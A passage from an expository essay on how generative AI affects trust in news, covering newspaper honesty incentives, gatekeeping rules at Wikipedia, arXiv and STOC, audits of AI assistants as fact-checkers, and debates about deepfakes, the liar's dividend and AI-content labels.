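The result depends on quick detection and steady income. The table keeps the same p and δ and changes the other conditions.

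| Conditions | Gain above which a deception pays |
|---|---|
| Readers find out within the year, and income from trust is steady | €9.0 million |
| Readers find out five years later | €5.3 million |
| Income from trust falls by 10% a year | €4.3 million |
| Readers have a one-in-five chance of ever finding out | €1.8 million |
| Readers find out five years later, and income falls by 10% a year | €1.5 million |

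Slow detection matters even more when the deception continues. A newspaper that replaces its reporters with unchecked AI text saves money every year until readers notice. If readers take five extra years to notice, the newspaper collects the saving six times before it loses anything, and a saving of €1.1 million a year is enough to make the change profitable. A newspaper that expects to close soon has a δ near zero and almost nothing to lose. Income from trust may also shrink as AI assistants answer questions that used to bring readers to publishers' sites.

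The model also has a solution in which readers expect every newspaper to deceive them and won't pay extra for any of them, so p is zero and honesty earns nothing. The model covers only deliberate deception, and a publisher with every reason to be honest can still make mistakes.

### What newspaper readers did after a quiz about fakes

The argument requires readers to reward outlets they trust, and a German experiment offers some evidence that they do. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, 94% of them subscribers, took a short quiz. About half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The control group saw real pictures and had to name the countries they came from.

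People who took the AI quiz got 28% of its questions right, compared with 88% in the control group. Afterwards they were more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and trusted every news source slightly less, by about 0.05. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by only 0.02 on a scale that went up to 3.

Yet they read the newspaper more. Campante and colleagues could track the browsing of about 6,000 participants, and those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits than the control group over the next three days. The difference faded within two weeks. After five months, about 3% of the AI quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the control group. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these extra subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

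They explain the result with a model in which AI fakes make every source less reliable but affect good outlets less. Readers can then trust a newspaper a little less and still want it more, because the alternatives have declined more. In the repeated game, this stronger demand would raise p and give the newspaper more reason to stay honest.

The evidence is limited to people who already liked the newspaper. Heavy readers made the extra visits, and light readers did not change their habits. The quiz did not affect how much people said they would pay for news. When the team repeated the survey with 1,683 other people in February 2026, the quiz had no measurable effect on worry or trust. The experiment also used pictures, not text. Most importantly, nobody tested what readers do when the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself misleads them, even though the threat of losing readers is supposed to keep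 the newspaper honest.

### Falling trust and undisclosed AI text

Surveys of the wider public are less encouraging. The Reuters Institute questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 Digital News Report. According to the University of Oxford, trust in news fell in 29 of those markets, and the overall share of people who trust most news fell to 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015.

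The decline may have more to do with news in general than with particular newspapers. The Philippine broadcaster GMA Network quotes the report's finding that, in the five countries where trust fell most, ratings of individual news brands fell much less than trust in news overall. The report attributes the decline mainly to growing concern about the information environment, along with attacks on journalists. This is somewhat reassuring for well-known newspapers, but if readers lose trust in outlets that have done nothing wrong, honesty becomes less profitable for all outlets.

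Some newspapers also give readers reason to doubt them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers, published in the summer of 2025. The AI detector Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

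Using AI is not deceptive in itself, and a weather report generated from good data may serve readers well. But Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles that the detector labelled fully AI-generated. They also checked 200 flagged articles by hand, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 outlets in that sample, 186 had no public policy on AI. Readers of such newspapers are unlikely to notice the change quickly, and the repeated game breaks down when readers are slow to notice.

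The pattern fits the model, since small local newspapers often have little money and few rivals who would expose their mistakes. A simpler explanation is that they have fewer staff. Size explains only part of the pattern, because the rate was above 15% at two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at Hearst. The comparison by size is also rough, because the circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and cover about half the articles. When Russell and colleagues averaged by newspaper instead of by article, the gap narrowed to 5.0% versus 8.5%. Some of the team work for the company that makes Pangram.

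Famous newspapers have a different weakness, which is that they put their reputations behind guest articles their reporters did not write. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion articles, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces came from prominent guests, including senators and chief executives.

### Whether readers can tell which institutions deserve trust

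Readers trust some sources much more than others. In the German experiment, the control group rated its trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at 2.91 out of 3 and in the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF at 2.8. The tabloid *Bild* got 0.82 and the social network X got 0.25. Most of the group pay for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, however, and *Bild*'s subscribers might well rank the outlets differently. The ratings also don't measure whether the more trusted outlets are more accurate.

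Other evidence suggests that people's politics influence what they believe. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and Santos Silva, 2025), 1,601 people in Spain and the United Kingdom each read three fake news items about gender, climate change or COVID-19. Their trust in an item depended on its topic and stance, and on their own age, gender and politics. Whether a person or ChatGPT had written the item made no significant difference, even though the experiment took place in June 2023, when ChatGPT was less capable than it is now.

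If readers judge newspapers the same way, they will punish some for printing unwelcome facts. Suppose one honest newspaper in ten loses its readers' trust each year for this reason. In the example above, the value of staying honest then falls from €9 million to €4.3 million, the same as when income shrinks by 10% a year. A newspaper might even gain readers by telling them false things they like to hear.

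Readers can judge a report better by looking for evidence that does not depend on whether they like it. For example, a newspaper that publishes corrections gives readers a record of its errors to check. Rules of thumb also help. Government, university and well-linked sites carry less AI text than the rest of the web, though this is not direct evidence of their accuracy. Most readers will not check records themselves, so they rely on other people to decide what is worth publishing.

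### Gatekeepers with too much to read

Encyclopedias, archives and conferences screen writing for readers, and machine-written text has given them far more to screen. They used to rely partly on evidence that a careless or dishonest author would find much harder to produce than a good one would, such as a well-written paper. They now need other evidence, and three of these institutions have each chosen a different kind.

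Wikipedia has tried to keep AI text out. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed to allow fast deletion of suspected AI articles, after one reviewer complained of an endless stream of terrible drafts. In March 2026, they banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use AI to copy-edit their own writing or to translate articles from other language editions.

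Volunteers enforce the ban with help from software. They look for leftover chatbot phrases and for invented or irrelevant references. An automatic filter has flagged possible AI text since December 2025 and possible AI-sourced citations since September 2026. Another tool warns people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden data. It catches careless copying but not retyped text.

On Wikipedia, an editor shows that a sentence can be trusted by doing the work of finding a reference that supports it. Anyone can check the reference without knowing who the editor is, which suits a site where most editors use pseudonyms. But a model can invent a reference in a second, while a volunteer may need a library to show that it is false. References therefore work as a signal of trust only as long as enough volunteers are willing to check them.

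arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers before peer review, allows authors to use AI but tightened its submission rules over the year (Gault, 2026). In January, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. In May, it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI text. Since 1 October, nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration at once.

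Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains the reason for the cap. Before AI, practical limits on how fast anyone could write papers meant that moderators only had to restrain the few people who went far beyond them. Those limits are gone. Submissions doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

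Submissions then rose again, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The record does not prove that the cap failed, because October is a day longer than September and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had been growing by about 3% a month on average, so growth may have slowed, but one month is too short to tell.

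Under the cap, authors signal that they value a paper by using one of their two monthly places on it. A researcher with five half-finished papers now has to choose the best two, but someone with a single worthless paper gives up nothing by submitting it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. Ten people who write together could still submit 20 papers a month by taking turns.

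STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, asks authors to show that they understand their own work. In explaining its 2027 rules, STOC says that people can now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding them, and so may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. Authors may use AI if they disclose it. They must put their names on their papers, post them publicly and submit no more than five.

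Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main ideas. Under the STOC instructions, the presenter cannot be AI-generated, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

A recorded explanation is the most promising of the three signals, because the easiest way to fake one is to learn much of the proof. An author who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon. Someone who got it from a model would have to study it before they could explain it convincingly, and by then they would know a good deal about it. They could also memorise a script, and nobody can question a recording, but anyone whose paper is accepted will face questions in person at the conference in June.

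The video is weaker evidence that the proof is correct, since people can sincerely explain a mistake. It also creates more work. The organisers expected up to 1,600 papers, twice the usual number, and the public STOC list has 1,665. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers may skip the videos, and many probably will unless a paper looks suspicious.

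Other conferences are moving in the same direction. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain that their conference on fairness and accountability in computing banned text from language models in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility. Wikipedia went the other way in 2026. One likely reason is that its articles have no named author to take responsibility, so its editors have to judge the text itself.

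### Whether reputation favours incumbents

Critics object that people who already have a reputation will benefit most. A good researcher with no contacts may struggle to find an established author to endorse a first paper on arXiv. Jacobs and colleagues warn that authors without an institutional affiliation may wait a couple of weeks for the submission system to verify them. At STOC, reviewers can now see authors' names, so they may give a famous author the benefit of the doubt.

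Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly to arXiv's cap, arguing that researchers who use AI well can now get from a question to a result in days, but the amount of science that enters the record depends on how much volunteers have time to read. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, so an author whose unusual work puzzles the moderators uses up a submission even though the paper isn't accepted.

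Defenders reply that newcomers also suffer when nobody filters. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the press that a small share of authors were taking up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers could wait days or weeks. An unknown author could once stand out by writing a careful paper. If every paper looks careful, busy readers will rely on names they know, and a new author with good ideas will be worse off.

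The rules also differ in whom they hurt. arXiv's cap mostly affects prolific authors, since a beginner rarely has three papers ready in one month. STOC's video needs only a laptop, and reviewers will ignore its production quality, so a student at an obscure university can do as well as a professor. But STOC's decision to name authors and arXiv's endorsement rule do help people who are already known. STOC says it names authors because people should stand behind their work and because names make conflicts of interest easier to avoid.

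Some disadvantage for newcomers is unavoidable, because a reputation that anyone could get at once would not be worth protecting. In the earlier example, suppose a disgraced newspaper could reopen under a new name and win full trust after three years. Deceiving its readers would then cost it €2.4 million in lost income instead of €9 million. If readers trusted every new name immediately, the newspaper would lose no income.

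Institutions can help honest newcomers earn trust sooner by letting established members vouch for them, as arXiv does and as Goldman suggested for experts. A newcomer then relies partly on the endorser's reputation. This preserves the incentive to be honest only if endorsers also lose standing when they vouch for bad work.

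## The case for AI assistants as fact-checkers

Institutions that screen writing are running short of people to read it, and supporters of AI assistants want machines to do much of the checking. An assistant can compare a claim with other sources and say whether it seems correct, which watermarks, signatures and personhood credentials don't do. It also needs no help from the author or publisher, so it can check an anonymous post as well as a signed article.

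### Speed, reach and languages

Professional fact-checkers can check only a small part of what people read. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab, down from 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025, and more than 30 stopped posting. R Street Institute's *Fact Checking in the Age of AI* argues that checking was slow because people had to compare each claim with primary sources by hand, and that AI could open it to everyone by "collapsing the cost of the fact-check".

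The social network X shows the difference in speed. Users there can reply to a post by tagging Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, and asking whether the post is true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. X also has Community Notes, where volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts received a visible note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

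Assistants also confirm true claims, which fact-checkers seldom do. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. A reader who doubts an accurate report needs an answer too, but X doesn't display notes that confirm a post.

An assistant can search in languages its user doesn't read. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, recalls in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that a chatbot found the only existing rebuttal of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and reported back to him. He now prefers to start with a chatbot when he looks for sources outside his field.

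Some people already use chatbots to check news sources. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source of news. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable. In Britain, one in five people now get news through AI, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom described in Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

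### From question to verdict

In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. If a reader asks an assistant with web access about the attack, the assistant works roughly as follows, and it can go wrong at every step.

1. **It interprets the question.** "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" already contains the false claim, and an assistant that tries to be helpful may go along with it. All six chatbots that NPR tested rejected this one.
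2. **It searches.** The assistant turns the question into search queries. In the first hours after an attack, there may be nothing accurate to find.
3. **It selects sources.** When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked about Prince William and the mayor of London, one of Google's Gemini models added a false statement about King Charles and supported it with links to fake news articles. Propagandists also plant pages for assistants to find.
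4. **It reads them.** Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, NPR reports.
5. **It writes a verdict.** Meta AI told NPR's testers that a French magazine had reported thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such story. The assistant did express doubts, but only in the sixth paragraph.

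If each of the five steps went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would go right only 77% of the time. Caulfield's remedy is to ask the assistant to look at the evidence again, which he says usually produces a better answer.

Readers can also check an answer themselves if it cites a source. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers on X named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. A reader who accepts one of these vague answers is using Grok itself as a trust anchor. A link lets readers base their trust on the source instead, but many don't follow links. In 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original, which is fewer than half of the chatbot users.

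### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied how people on X use the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity. In the latest version, they counted 1,555,275 fact-checking requests in English between February and September 2025. In the February 2026 version, such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants. Most concerned politics, economics and current events.

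For that version, professional fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts. Grok's replies on X agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The gap between assistants and people was statistically significant. Versions of Grok that the team accessed through xAI's API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Wack and Warren report newer figures from the September version, in which three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3%.

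An agreement rate of 58% is better than it sounds, because even an assistant that was never wrong would disagree with a fact-checker whenever the fact-checker was wrong. Suppose there are three possible ratings, and each fact-checker independently picks the right one 75% of the time, with mistakes split evenly between the other two. Two fact-checkers would both be right on 56% of posts and make the same mistake on another 3%, so they would agree on 59%. An assistant that was never wrong would agree with each of them on only 75% of posts. One that agreed with them 58% of the time would be right about 73% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers.

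The fact-checkers' agreement with one another is therefore the right benchmark for whether an assistant could replace one of them. But it doesn't show how often the assistant or the fact-checkers are right, and a published fact check usually involves an editor as well as a single rater. It also doesn't show which posts the assistant gets wrong. People may disagree mostly about ambiguous posts, while an assistant may also misjudge clear ones. With only 188 posts, chance alone could move the figures by several points, so the near-tie in the September version doesn't establish that Grok-3 was as good as a person.

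### Whether people believe the answers

Renault and colleagues also showed 1,592 Americans fact checks from the assistants. The checks made their beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, which did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, the people who asked Grok for checks were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats.

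A general dislike of machines doesn't seem to stop people from accepting fact checks that involve AI. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people. Fact checks still helped participants tell true from false when they knew AI had been involved.

Longer conversations can change even firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, which suggests that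 the arguments themselves changed people's minds. In both studies the model could respond at length to each person's own reasons, which a one-minute reply on X rarely does.

AI fact-checks also persuade people when they are wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's checks did not reliably help people judge headlines and could lower their belief in true ones. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested chatbots that searched the web and that participants could question freely. These chatbots helped people judge recent headlines, but their wrong verdicts still misled people.

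In the newer experiment, the chatbots could search, the researchers had set them up for fact-checking, and the participants used them live instead of reading screenshots. Any of these differences from the older experiment could explain the improvement. Either way, an assistant that people believe helps them only to the extent that it is accurate.

### What the audits measured

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest international audits of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries scored more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to common questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" The journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer, according to the German broadcaster DW,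 which took part. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, including outdated or invented information.

An answer could therefore be correct and still count as faulty, for example if it credited the wrong source. The assistants were also improving. Comparing only the BBC's own tests, EBU and BBC researchers found that the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier round published in February 2025. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results the following summer, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

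NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, uses harder questions. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims spreading online, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Searching in other languages also has risks. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed it.

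In May, the start-up Forum AI published a test of four chatbots on more than 3,100 news questions. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures, 90% of the election answers failed.

In July, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time.

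| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Common questions about the news | Any significant issue | 45% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims spreading online | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | News questions (elections only here) | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories that states had spread | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |

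None of these rates measures how often an assistant misleads an ordinary user, because none of the audits used a random sample of what people ask. Google made this objection to NPR, calling its queries rare. The auditors also have their own interests. Broadcasters compete with assistants for readers, and a company that sells ratings gains if people worry about unreliable sources. These interests don't justify dismissing the figures, since the assistants' makers have opposing interests, but an auditor can raise or lower a failure rate a good deal by choosing the questions.

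NPR's test is the most useful of the four because it compared assistants with what readers would otherwise use. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. NPR counted a search page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. This was generous to the search engines, since a reader might still click on a bad link among good ones. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half.

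An assistant with such a record can still provide useful evidence. Suppose it confirms 90% of true claims and wrongly confirms 25% of false ones. Its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 3.6, so a reader who began with even odds can be 78% sure that the claim is true. If only one in five such claims is true, the reader can be only 47% sure after the same confirmation. A failure to confirm is stronger evidence, because it is 7.5 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one.

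From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked several models a neutral question about each new claim they were checking, just before publishing their own article on it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months but didn't report how many questions they asked, so the error rate is unknown. Most of the errors involved pictures and video. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model said that a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real.

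Google objected that the Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) were out of date, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI objected that Full Fact used its programming interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. These are reasonable points about what the public would have seen. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then Gemini could find the charity's published articles.

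A later test, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's staff scored the answers to 22 questions by hand. Many of these answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum. Some gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

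### Where the right answers come from

Better evidence improves an assistant's accuracy more than better reasoning does, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study tested how well 15 models could predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims. The six possible ratings ran from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The score for each model is its macro F1, which combines two measures for each rating and averages the result over all six. The first is how often the model is right when it uses the rating, and the second is the share of claims with that rating that it identifies. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores at most about 0.17.

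The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that AI models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages. Giving the models relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles raised the best setup's score from 0.27 to 0.90.

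That database contained PolitiFact's own conclusions, so the models were largely looking up the answer. The experiment shows that they can recognise and apply a good fact check, which helps readers who would never have found it. It is weak evidence of how well the models would judge claims that nobody has checked.

Full Fact saw the same dependence outside the laboratory. After it published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer, and Grok and one Gemini model cited the charity's work on other claims. But even after publication, two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real.

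Assistants may also reduce the supply of human checks they draw on. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found in a working paper that volunteers wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from the earlier trend. A three-month comparison can't rule out other causes, and Renault and colleagues noticed the same decline but did not claim that Grok had caused it.

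Since September 2025, X has let AI systems draft Community Notes, which volunteers then rate. Human Progress' *LLMs Show Promising Capabilities for Fact Checking on Social Media* describes one such system, which examines text, images and video, searches the web and X, and writes a note with its findings. By early January 2026, AI systems were writing about 18% of the notes that volunteers had rated helpful, up from 11% in December. Waiting for ratings loses some of the assistant's speed, but it gives people who disagree with a draft a say before it appears under the post.

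## The case against new trust signals, and what labels do to readers

Sceptics doubt that readers need new trust signals such as watermarks, signatures, personhood credentials and automatic fact-checks. In their view, people have always judged text by its source, false text was never scarce, and most of it goes unread because attention is limited. If they are right, labelling AI text would do little good and might lead readers to doubt accurate writing.

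### Why more false text may not find more readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. False stories are free and plentiful, yet the average internet user sees very few, and a small, very active group consumes most of them. These people have no special access, but they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Cheaper production would matter if many people wanted false stories and couldn't find them, but Simon and colleagues see no evidence of such unmet demand.

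AI could also make false text look more professional, and it can improve reliable journalism, which people read far more of. Suppose someone reads 98 reliable articles a month and two misleading ones. If AI makes reliable articles 5% more appealing, they will read about five more of them. To gain as many reads, misleading articles would have to become about 245% more appealing, which is 49 times the improvement. Simon and colleagues put this factor between 20 and 100.

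In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Dolezal and colleagues did not find more factual errors on new web pages, which fits this view, though their sample was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

The argument about attention applies best to people who choose what they read. arXiv's moderators can't ignore a bad submission the way a reader can ignore a bad website, so the supply of bad submissions matters a great deal to them. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies. They say little about errors that publishers introduce by accident, because they expect publishers to control their own use of AI. Russell and colleagues' study of American newspapers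 suggests that some small newspapers have not controlled theirs.

The sceptics don't oppose every new signal. Simon and colleagues want stronger news institutions and include provenance records among the practices journalists may need to develop.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Some philosophers fear that fakes will do most of their damage by weakening trust in genuine recordings. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that audio and video recordings regulate testimony. A recording can show that a minister's account of a meeting is false. Knowing that a recording might exist also gives the minister a reason to be honest, even if nobody ever plays it. If people can dismiss any recording as a fake, recordings no longer expose false accounts or deter people from giving them.

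Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, describes the loss in terms of information. He uses an account developed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a signal carries information about an event by changing the event's probability:

information in bits = log₂(probability after the signal / probability before it)

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a mayor took a bribe. If the mayor took it, a video will surface half the time, and if not, a fake will surface one time in a thousand. Seeing a video then raises the probability to 98%, which provides 3.3 bits of information. If cheap tools raise the rate of fakes to 5%, the same video raises the probability only to 53% and provides 2.4 bits. The viewer loses this evidence even if they never believe a fake. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis warned that videos and photographs could become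 "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that such warnings misunderstand why people could trust recordings. People have manipulated photographs and film for as long as both have existed. Viewers have always relied on the people who make, edit and publish recordings to follow social norms about manipulation. According to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, a short version of his argument, deepfakes show that some people break these norms, which is bad news but no reason for general scepticism. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also doubts that technical quality is what makes a fake believable.

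The history is a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't refute Fallis's arithmetic. Norms were easier to maintain when a convincing fake took skill, and the rate of fakes can rise even if most people still follow the norms. Habgood-Coote's emphasis on people suggests a remedy. If a careful broadcaster has checked the mayor's video, the viewer should consider how often fakes fool that broadcaster, which may be far less often than fakes appear on the web.

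### How far arguments about video apply to text

The form of a text never proved anything, because anyone who could write could invent a quotation. An anonymous transcript was always about as good evidence as a drawing. Fallis's argument therefore applies mainly to kinds of writing that used to take expertise. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which reviewers mistook about a third of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. Some evidence is lost, but less than in the mayor's case, because a polished abstract was never as strong evidence as a video.

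Rini's argument applies to text indirectly. Readers can trust a newspaper's quotation from a speech partly because a recording could expose a misquotation. If recordings can no longer do that, written reports become harder to check, including those written entirely by people.

### Whether liars profit from the existence of fakes

Someone incriminated by a genuine recording can call it a fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) measures the dividend as the doubt that remains about a genuine recording. In the mayor's case, it rises from 2% to 47% as fakes become more common. A liar may benefit even if no one believes the fakes, and the sceptics' evidence about low exposure to false stories doesn't address this harm.

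A denial can also have procedural value even if the judges eventually reject it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who tells the International Criminal Court that someone cloned the voice in an incriminating video.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work on voters. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 Americans read about or watched real scandals over insensitive or embarrassing remarks by four politicians. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version the politician said that it is hard to know what is true these days, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

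After a written report, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable towards the politician.

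The denials had no significant effect against video in three of four tests. In the fourth, shortly after the 2022 elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. This fits Rini's view that recordings discipline testimony, and suggests that they still did so in 2022. Video generators have improved greatly since then, so the result may no longer hold. The wording of the denials also differed, because politicians facing a video had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, while those facing a written report only had to call it false.

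It is less clear that AI causes the dividend. Simon and colleagues think a denial's success depends mainly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the person making it. In the experiments, claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing, but Schiff and colleagues conclude only that it worked at least as well as a plain denial, which politicians have always used. The experiments also didn't vary how common participants thought fakes were, so they don't show that the dividend grows as fakes spread.

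The effect on belief is uncertain too. In the last experiment, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% of those who saw one denial and 35% of those who saw the other. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no clear effect. The denials did not generally reduce trust in the media. *Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the research, adds that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

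### What an "AI-generated" label does to belief

The EU's labelling rules rest on the assumption that readers benefit from knowing when AI wrote a text. Altay and Gilardi tested how a label changes belief in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). In 2023, they showed almost 2,000 Americans 16 news headlines, half of them true. Participants saw ChatGPT's version of half the headlines and the human-written original of the rest. On a six-point scale, they rated either how accurate each headline was or how willing they were to share it.

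When every AI headline had a label, the label lowered ratings by 0.17 points, with about the same drop for true and false headlines. Ratings of human headlines that the researchers deliberately mislabelled as AI fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. Overall, the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered ratings of false headlines by 9.33.

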